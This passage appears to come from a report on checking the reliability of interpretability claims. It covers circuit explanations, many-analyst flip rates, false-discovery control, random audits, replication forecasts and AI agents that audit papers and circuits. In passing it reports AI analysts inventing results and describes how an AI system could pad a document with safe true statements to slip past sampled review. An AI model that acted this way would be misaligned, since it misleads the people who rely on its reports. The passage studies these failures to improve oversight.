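The strongest test turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, works out how far the right answer's score leads the others, and then calculates how much the real network could differ from the ideal one. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the difference can cut that lead by at most 6, the real network must also choose the right answer. If the difference could cut it by 12, the program can't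 guarantee the right answer. A good explanation should give a high guaranteed accuracy, and calculating it should take less time than testing every input.

The program based on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks trained on card shuffles. The program based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took about a third of the time needed to test every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined those and found that many differed from their account, for instance because some necessary neurons were missing.

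A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove that an explanation is false. All the networks had the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the coset program more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee shows that the explanation contains enough correct detail to establish what the network will do on inputs nobody has run, a test that neither earlier account had passed. It doesn't rule out a fourth account that would do equally well.

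*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes the two original papers as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. Work by Wu and colleagues suggests the papers were easier to compare, since they used the same task and design and their observations fit together exactly. But it took a third team to see this, even though both papers had passed peer review and the network was about as simple as possible.

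### Many analysts, one dataset

Other sciences have measured how often competent researchers disagree about the same evidence. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups analysing the same brain scans to answer the same questions got different results. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine didn't.

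A flip rate expresses this disagreement as the probability that two randomly chosen analyses reach different conclusions. If N analyses reach several different conclusions, and n_c of them reach conclusion c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 among three conclusions. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6, meaning that 60% of pairs of analyses disagree. The flip rate for the referee study is 44%.

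That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because two teams with almost the same estimate count as disagreeing if only one is just past the significance threshold. A cutoff can exaggerate disagreement about features in the same way. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small sparse autoencoders from three random starting points and checked which known features they recovered. For 55% of the features, whether the feature was recovered depended on the starting point, but the average similarity between the learned and true features hardly changed.

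Studies with many human teams can take years to organise, so they are rare. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead had four language models carry out nearly 5,000 complete analyses of three datasets, including the one about referees. They specified exactly what quantity to estimate, so the models could not disagree simply because they were answering different questions. Another AI system checked each analysis and rejected a third of them for problems such as invented results. Among the remaining analyses, estimates of one effect still ranged from negative to positive.

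Bertran and colleagues could also influence the results through the analysts' instructions. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between analysts who were told it was implausible and those who were encouraged to search hard for support. The checker rejected 23% of the analyses by analysts with neutral instructions and 57% of those by analysts encouraged to search hardest, but it accepted the other 43%.

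When analyses take little effort to run, it is much easier to report only the convenient ones. If 30% of defensible analyses support a hypothesis, someone who runs ten independent ones has a 97% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A reader who sees only that analysis can't find the problem by checking it, because it contains no mistake, so the reader needs to see the others too. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran the same models repeatedly on one task with identical instructions and settings, and found that the results still varied.

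### A multiverse of circuits

A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every defensible combination of choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale did this for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences with the right name, as in the earlier "name-mover" example about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find a circuit, what to replace the removed parts with, and how to measure success. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and publicly recorded the plan before the main run.

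The study planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A program then wrote a short statement for each circuit, giving its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. A company might file a statement like this with EU regulators.

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, 41% of the total, described a large circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common, 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Using the same measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so almost all of the disagreement came from the researcher's choices.

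Much of the disagreement, however, came from differences in circuit size. By Mahale's counts, 84% of the large circuits lay mainly in early layers, and 74% of the small ones lay mainly in late layers. A large circuit and a small one can describe the same network without contradicting each other. Between circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement fell to 27.5%. It was 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same sizes, so the discovery methods do find some real structure. The table shows the rates for some of the sizes.

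| Connections in the circuit | Number of analyses | Real circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Nearly 90% of the same-size pairs involve circuits with 10 or 10,000 connections, so the 27.5% is mostly an average of 45% and 0%. Random circuits of 1,000 connections agreed perfectly only because a random set that large touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement. Real circuits of that size still disagreed about half the time.

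These figures apply to one small model and one task. They also depend on which analyses remained. Of the 7,561 that did, 52% used the same measure of success, which was supposed to account for only a quarter. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

A multiverse can also omit choices that nobody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from the AI analysts' work did not fit the categories Bertran and colleagues had prepared, and that one such decision changed a conclusion. A low flip rate is therefore reassuring only about the choices that someone varied.

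### Whether different circuits describe one computation

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which the prompt contains a sequence such as "A B C D" and later repeats "A B C", and the model should continue with "D". They drew the words from four groups, from rare to common, plus a mixed group, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which might suggest that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

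But the circuits for one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common words didn't disrupt the copying. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks that did use different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests would therefore probably have detected a large difference in the copying task, though they could have missed one smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

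Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, was 0.015.

This is good evidence that the circuits don't behave alike when run by themselves, but weaker evidence that the full model uses several mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so their answers are close to guesses, which would be unrelated even if each circuit were a fragment of the same mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence, but their few mistakes could result from removing the rest of the model.

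The two studies are compatible, since Makou and colleagues kept the same discovery method and changed only the words, while Mahale changed the method and studied a different task and model. Both give researchers reason not to call a single result "the circuit" for a behaviour. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also warn against a common way of testing circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

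### When a rival explanation matters

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be the only one that fits, as long as people can use it to predict and control what a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends this pragmatic view. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, and asks researchers to state which questions they will use it to answer and how they will measure its errors. Physics offers some support for this view, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and engineers can use whichever is more convenient.

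The pragmatic view has already been useful in one dispute. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that some interventions may activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think stating these different aims resolved the disagreement. Using an unusual pathway may be acceptable for steering a model, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

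This view reduces the problem but does not remove it, because rival explanations that have given the same predictions on every test so far, such as the labels "denial" and "deception" in the earlier example, may give different ones in the cases that matter. A behaviour is also harder to control when several mechanisms can each produce it. If a model has two routes to a harmful answer, an explanation that describes only one of them may predict the model's ordinary behaviour very well. But a developer who relies on it to remove the behaviour will block one route and leave the other open.

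## Deciding which claims to check when most cannot be

Searching for rival explanations takes so much expert time that nobody could do it for 300,000 labels. Most labels will get one automated test at best. How strongly a pass supports a label depends partly on the test and partly on what share of all the labels are correct.

### How wrong labels pass a good test

Suppose 10% of the 300,000 labels are correct, and a test passes 80% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones. It passes 24,000 of the 30,000 correct labels and 13,500 of the 270,000 wrong ones. So 36% of the labels that pass are wrong, even though the test rejects 95% of wrong labels. If half the labels were correct, only 6% of those that pass would be wrong. Researchers seldom know the share of labels that are correct, called the base rate, so they can't work out from the test's error rates alone how many of the passing labels are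 wrong.

A second test with the same pass rates would leave 19,200 correct labels and 675 wrong ones, or about 3% wrong, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But the mistakes are usually related. For example, if both tests use texts in which every lie is a denial, a feature that responds to denial but is labeled "deception" will pass both.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

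In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that makes a test stricter when few of the claims in a batch look good. Researchers first calculate a p-value for each label, which is the probability of scoring at least this well if the label had nothing to do with the feature. They rank the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose the share of false discoveries they will tolerate, q, and find the last rank k at which

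p₍k₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of false labels among those accepted at or below a chosen level, q. Researchers rank the labels from the smallest p-value to the largest. Each label's limit is q times its rank, divided by the total number of labels. Researchers find the last label whose p-value is within its limit, then accept it and all those ranked before it. Suppose five labels have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.6, and q is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so researchers accept the first three labels. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, they would also have accepted the fourth. At the same q, if 30,000 labels out of 300,000 pass, the last of them needs a p-value of 0.005 or less.

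On average, no more than a share q of the accepted labels will be false discoveries if the p-values are accurate and the tests are independent. The guarantee also holds for some kinds of positive dependence. For the guarantee to hold under any kind of dependence, researchers must divide every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 13 for 300,000 labels. They must also count every label they tested, including those they dropped.

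For interpretive claims, the bigger difficulty is defining a false discovery. The procedure counts a label as a true discovery if it has any real relation to the feature. "Deception" meets this criterion for a denial feature because many lies are denials. The procedure could therefore work as intended and still accept thousands of labels that give the wrong meaning.

Researchers can also use decoys to estimate how many claims pass a check by luck. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) does this for numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Its checker looks for each number in the project's result files, then repeats the search for decoy claims that are identical except for the value. If the decoys match just as easily, the original match is weak evidence for the claim. Researchers could do the same for labels by testing each feature with the label of another, randomly chosen feature. If 5% of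 these decoys pass, luck accounts for at most about 15,000 of the 37,500 labels that passed, or 40%, which is close to the true 36%. But a random feature's label is usually very wrong, so decoys provide little information about near misses, and somebody has to examine some of the labels to count those.

### What a random audit can show

If experts check 299 labels drawn at random from a large batch and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is below 1%. If 1% of the labels were wrong, they would get this result less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). 299 checks are enough whether the batch has 30,000 labels or 30 million. To reach the same conclusion while allowing for one error, they need 473 checks in total, and they have to choose that number before they start.

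The calculation works only if every label in the batch has the same chance of being drawn. If a company picks the 299 labels with the highest scores, auditors can't infer anything about the rest from a clean result. The same is true if the people who wrote the labels know which ones the auditors will see, so the batch has to be final before anyone draws the sample. The checks must also be accurate. If experts notice only half of the wrong labels, they can conclude from 299 clean checks only that the error rate is below 2%.

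An error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 3,000 wrong labels in a batch of 300,000, and the audit doesn't show which they are. Someone who relies on ten unchecked labels from that batch could have a nearly 10% chance of using at least one that is wrong.

An audit is even less informative when a single error matters, as it might in a long AI-written report or a reading of a model's internal state. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a document with n claims, f of them false, of which a reviewer checks b at random. The chance that the reviewer misses every false claim is

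q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a share p of all documents contain no false claims, the probability that a document is sound after passing is p/(p + (1 − p)q). Suppose half of all documents are sound, the others contain two false claims each, and the reviewer checks five claims.

| Claims in the document | Chance that a bad document passes | Chance that a document that passed is sound |
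|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

With 80 claims, a pass raises the reviewer's estimate from 50% to only 53%. Raising it to 80% would take 40 checks. An author or AI system can also make a document more likely to pass by padding it with safe, true statements. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments matched the formula closely, but they used claims whose truth was already known and a checker that never made mistakes, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic.

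These figures don't conflict with the rule of 299. A fixed number of checks can show that errors are rare in a batch of any size, but the number needed to show that there are none grows with the batch.

### Choosing what to check

When researchers check claims at random, they spend most of their time on claims that hardly matter. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* acknowledges that random selection gives the best estimate of a field's reproducibility, but the researchers chose from the most cited papers of 2010 to 2012 because they had limited resources and saw no need to replicate findings without impact. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes a compromise for AI-generated work, with automated checks for everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review where the stakes are high.

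A simple way to compare claims is to multiply the chance that a claim is wrong by the harm of relying on it if it is, then divide by the hours a check would take. The example below uses invented figures, measures harm in hours of wasted work, and assumes that a check always finds the error in time to prevent it.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Hours to check | Hours saved per hour of checking |
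|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label in a monitor for harmful answers | 20% | 1,000 | 40 | 5 |
| A definition used in 50 later analyses | 5% | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| A surprising label that nobody uses | 80% | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| A routine label that nobody uses | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The definition comes first because so much other work depends on it, even though it is the least likely to be wrong. The order can easily change. For example, if a failure of the monitor could injure people, 1,000 hours would greatly understate the harm.

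Researchers often don't know how much depends on a claim. Ma suggests that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions, with links showing what supports what. For each claim, software could then count what would lose support if that claim were wrong. Citation counts are a poor substitute for this measure. *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies*, written for sports science, rejected them as a criterion for choosing studies to replicate, partly because they favour older papers and fashionable topics.

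Surprise is a reasonable sign of error, since a claim that contradicts good evidence is less likely to be true. But if researchers check only surprising claims, they won't check the ones they already expected. For example, a "deception" label on a feature that was active during lies would surprise nobody, so it would go unchecked. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* finds no consensus on what makes a study worth replicating, and recommends that researchers record why they chose each one. Similar records for interpretive claims would at least show outsiders which kinds are never chosen for checking.

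### Whether forecasts find the weak claims

The chance that a claim is wrong is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. One way to estimate it is to ask many people to forecast whether a finding will replicate. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if the finding replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it will.

*Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled replication forecasts from four projects in the social sciences and found that outcomes had a correlation of 0.58 with market prices and 0.56 with survey forecasts. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 76 of 104 studies, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report a lower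 correlation of 0.43 for markets on classic psychology findings, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The traders expected 70% of the findings to replicate, and 57% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues see forecasts as a complement to replication, not a replacement.

These markets covered studies that researchers had already decided to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, instead used market prices to choose which studies to replicate. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 experiments, then replicated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. They also replicated two of the other 17, chosen at random. If those 17 had no chance of being replicated, traders would have had no reason to bet on a study they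 expected to land in the middle, because nobody would find out whether they were right.

The largest forecasting effort was part of SCORE, a US government-funded programme on the credibility of social science. Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares them with 37 replications. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, either team's forecasts would rank the replicated paper higher about 76% of the time. Their typical accuracy on single papers was 73% and 68%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% and 78%, but it uses whichever measure gave each method its highest score.

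Machines have done worse at this, though recent entries are better. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's automated systems could not tell replicable claims from others. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner) describes a later public competition. No team beat a constant forecast of 50% in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and only eight of 15 did in the third, in August 2026. In that third round, 61% of the claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in their bottom fifth. There were only 41 claims, so a fifth is about eight, and each team's result comes from its best-performing model. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which people traded alongside algorithms. These markets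 mostly did at least as well as the algorithms alone, except in marketing and education, but with five studies per field those exceptions could easily be chance.

Forecasts of this quality are modestly useful. If half of all claims fail, checking 20 at random will find about 10 failures. Checking 20 from the bottom fifth of forecasts would find about 14, at the failure rate in the August results.

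It is unclear how much of this carries over to interpretive claims. A market needs an outcome that everyone will accept, and even successful replication can be defined in several ways. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for SCORE's replications, depending on which of 13 criteria is used. Nobody could settle a bet on whether a feature "really" means deception. Traders could instead bet on whether the feature's label will predict its activations on 100 new texts that another team chooses, but the price would not distinguish that label from rivals that make the same predictions.

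### Grading claims by how deeply people have checked them

Because most claims will wait a long time to be checked, several authors want each one to carry a status. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims to check first. Each claim's status would reflect how deeply people have checked it, and would change only under explicit conditions. Unchecked AI-generated claims would count as provisional knowledge.

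The most detailed scale, from *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026), has six levels and applies to data analyses in which AI agents wrote the code.

| Level | What the researchers have added |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | A full change history and tests that cover nearly all the code |
| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how they used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for getting the same results, which they have followed themselves |
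| 4. Traceable | Raw data, the prompts and a record of every change |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with a different AI agent, which agrees within limits published in advance |
| 6. Attested | Public statements by independent researchers that they have regenerated the results too |

Barnes stresses that even Level 6 doesn't show that a result is true, since the observations may be faulty or several agents may have made the same mistake. For example, the wrong label "deception" on a denial feature could reach Level 6 if every team tested it on similar texts.

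For mathematics, *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) has a shorter scale based on who or what checked the reasoning: nobody (A-0), the authors (A-1), independent experts (A-2), or a proof assistant such as Lean (A-3). The order is debatable, since an expert might catch a wrong formal statement that Lean would accept.

All these schemes depend on readers paying attention to a claim's status, but people who cite a claim usually leave its status out. Later authors may then treat a guess as a fact, as Boyle came to do with the "spring" of the air. A partial remedy is to give no claim a higher status than the claims it rests on. Software could enforce this rule if authors published maps like Ma's, but it couldn't stop people from dropping the word "provisional" in conversation or in a press release.

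The other weakness is that claims that attract little interest may stay provisional forever. Barnes expects that in the near term people will take only high-profile results to Level 6. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations in their first three years, and citations do not predict whether a finding replicates. The study models a system in which scientists replicate mainly findings that attract interest, which saves a lot of effort and does little harm if nobody uses the others. But an AI system such as Kosmos reads so many papers that it may build on a claim that has never interested anyone. Reserving some checks for randomly chosen claims would give every claim a chance of being checked, and would show whether the neglected ones hold up less often than the rest.

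### A plan for 10,000 interpretations and 200 hours

Suppose a team has 10,000 machine-written labels and 200 hours of expert time. As before, 10% of the labels are correct, and an automated test passes 80% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones. The test passes 1,250 labels, of which 450 are wrong, and rejects 8,750, of which 200 are correct. The team knows how many labels passed and failed, but not the percentages or how many labels in each group are correct. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) analyses the use of a quick, unreliable screen to allocate a limited number of careful checks.

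In a quick check, an expert spends 15 minutes trying the label on new texts and looking for an obvious rival. A thorough check takes five hours and includes interventions. Both times are guesses, and the team should replace them with measured times after the first day.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree in writing on what counts as a wrong label | 10 |
| Quick checks of 200 random labels that passed the test | 50 |
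| Quick checks of 80 random labels that failed it | 20 |
| Second opinions on 40 of these, without sight of the first, and time to resolve disagreements | 20 |
| Thorough checks of the 15 labels with the most to lose per hour of checking | 75 |
| Thorough checks of 5 random labels that the quick checks approved | 25 |

The first set of quick checks should find about 72 wrong labels out of 200. That would put the error rate among labels that passed at 36%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 43%. If a quick check really takes an hour, the same 50 hours cover only 50 labels, and the interval widens to 24% to 50%.

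Among the 80 rejected labels, the experts should find about two correct ones. If they find 20, the test is rejecting about 2,200 correct labels and needs to be fixed before anyone relies on it. The five random thorough checks test whether the quick checks are reliable. If half of the labels that the quick checks approve would fail a thorough check, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will fail.

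The team should reserve its 15 thorough checks for labels that someone is about to use in a monitor, an audit or a published argument, whether or not they passed the automated test. If more than 15 labels are about to be used, the team can delay some of those uses or ask for more hours.

By the end, the experts will have looked at 300 labels at most, or 3% of the batch. The team can still publish the others with a status that includes the measured error rate, such as "passed an automated test; experts rejected 36% of a random sample of such labels". Readers are less likely to mistake a label with this status for a settled result than one marked "provisional", and they will know to check it before using it.

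## Using AI systems to check interpretations

In the plan above, experts check at most 3% of the labels. AI systems could check all of them, but how much that helps depends on the kind of check. They are fairly reliable at rerunning code and tracing a claim to its source, and they are quickly getting better at finding mistakes in papers. They are much less reliable at judging whether an interpretation is sound.

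### Tracing claims to code and sources

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes Chain-of-Evidence, a standard for papers written by AI systems. Under this standard, every claim must lead back, through recorded steps, to something a reader can inspect. For example, a score must lead to an experiment's log, a citation to a real publication, and a description of a method to the code that ran. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) adds that the chain must also support the claim.

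The Google team turned part of this standard into an automated audit and applied it to 75 papers by five AI research systems, including the team's own, ScientistOne. The papers dealt with computing problems such as cutting the cost of sending data through cloud networks.

| What the audit checks | How | ScientistOne | The other four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported score comes back | Reruns the code | 12 of 12 papers | 5 to 11 of 12 |
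| The code obeys the task's rules | Language models read it and vote | 15 of 15 | 5 to 15 of 15 |
| The cited works exist | Searches academic databases | All 337 references | 79% to 100% of references |
| The paper describes the method that ran | Language models compare text and code, and vote | 14 of 15 | 3 to 12 of 15 |

Rerunning the code exposed some serious errors. One paper tried to maximise a measure where lower is better, so its worst result looked like its best. Another reported a score of 25.39, but that came from a different version of the program, and the submitted version scored 22.79. But a failed rerun doesn't always mean that a score is false. Several programs from one system crashed only because their helper files were missing, and the researchers had to work that out by hand.

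A program also traced 627 of the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers to a matching log entry. Most of the 12 failures were errors by the program, such as treating the "80GB" in a description of a graphics chip as an experimental result.

The two checks that rely on language models' votes are weaker. One program rearranged the values in a table to inflate its score, but only two of five judge models flagged it, so the audit counted it as clean. People reviewed the papers and references that the first three checks had flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find violations that the judges missed. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a similar tool, ReAgent, which reads and runs an AI agent's code to see whether it matches the paper.

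Google's audit doesn't check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. Meng and colleagues also exclude qualitative observations and theoretical properties from their list of claim types, because judging them takes expertise that is hard to automate. A paper that wrongly labels the denial feature a deception detector could pass, because a rerun would reproduce the activations, the references would exist and the code would match the description.

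Even papers that did well in the audit had weaknesses of this kind. An AI reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness and accepted six of 15. It often flagged missing comparisons with earlier methods, and some rejected papers used exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal". The reviewer ran on a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that also wrote the papers, so it may have overlooked other problems.

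### Finding mistakes in papers

When the code isn't available, a checker has to find mistakes in the paper itself. Language models were bad at this in 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error, or about one match for every 15 objections that didn't. Some of the unmatched objections may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, though Son and colleagues thought this very unlikely.

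Newer models do better on at least part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers, without extra computing effort. The paper compares this with the old figure of 21.1%, but all 29 errors were in equations or proofs, which were already o3's strongest category. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in SPOT but none of the duplicated images. The new sample is also small. If Gemini found 15 of the 29 errors, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 69%.

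A high detection rate is useless if the model flags nearly everything, because an editor still can't tell which papers are bad. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three openly available models were given full articles from eight journals and asked whether each had "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 flagged almost every article, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Some of these objections may be right, but the share of articles flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal.

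SPOT also contains only definite mistakes, such as wrong derivations, reused images, mismatched numbers and mislabelled chemicals. Son and colleagues left out any error that the original authors had not acknowledged. A good score on SPOT therefore doesn't show that a model would notice that a feature labelled "deception" actually responds to denials.

### Repeating published analyses of circuits

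One way to test whether AI can judge interpretations is to have it repeat an analysis that experts have already done. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published circuit analyses. Most of the components in these circuits were attention heads, parts of a language model that pass on information from earlier words.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what they did. For each component, it studied experimental results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments, going through 4.5 rounds on average. It could, for instance, replace a head's output with its output on another sentence, or write new sentences. One of the circuits completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John. To test whether a head in that circuit depended on people's names, the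 agent tried "The company sent a proposal to".

Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched its explanations to the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the human experts, though it rarely agreed with them completely. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, did about as well. The agent's greater autonomy brought no consistent gain by this measure, but the measure gives no credit for testing a hypothesis or ruling out a rival.

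Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the measure itself. One published analysis describes a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends mainly to the token just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be accurate for the sentences in the original study, but an agent that correctly reported the head's wider behaviour would have received a lower score for disagreeing with the experts.

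The agent may also have known some answers beforehand. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of the best-known circuit, the one that completes the sentence about John, and say what each did. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering it too. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For another circuit, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

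To test how much Claude relied on its memory of the paper, the researchers mixed the real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's performance hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. It then fell substantially, so Claude was not simply reciting the paper. At lower levels of shuffling, Claude may have used its memory to make up for the missing data, or enough of the real pattern may have remained for it to recognise.

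### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, then giving one head the other's connection strengths should hardly change what the model predicts. They make two separate swaps. One exchanges the connections that decide which words a head looks at (KQ), and the other exchanges the connections that decide what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average effect:

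dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the model's predictions for the next word. It is zero if the predictions don't change.

The test then measures whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups. For each head, a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.75, and swapping the two distances gives −0.75. The table gives the average scores for the five tasks that Haklay and colleagues tested this way.

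| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Choosing the right name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Naming an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

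The AI systems did better than chance on every task, but usually worse than the experts. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the experts' groupings, which is some evidence that the test measures something real. In the fifth, Pythia-160M, there was almost no relation between score and agreement.

The swap test can show that heads belong together, but it doesn't use their descriptions, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly and labelled every group wrongly would get the same score. The test could also separate two heads that do the same job in different layers, if they take input in different forms. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

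### Circuits with known roles

Another way to avoid doubtful or memorised answers is to build circuits whose workings are known in advance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had made from short programs and then trained to resemble ordinary networks. One network computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". Its first component marks each "x" and its second averages the marks. The programs give the true role of all 163 components across the networks.

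The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, plans an intervention to test the hypothesis, and writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models, and the table shows the results for the three strongest.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right category of role, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% |
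| Quality of the description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% |

An agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44% of the time, so the category scores are less impressive than they look. Descriptions were harder to get right, and many were only partly correct.

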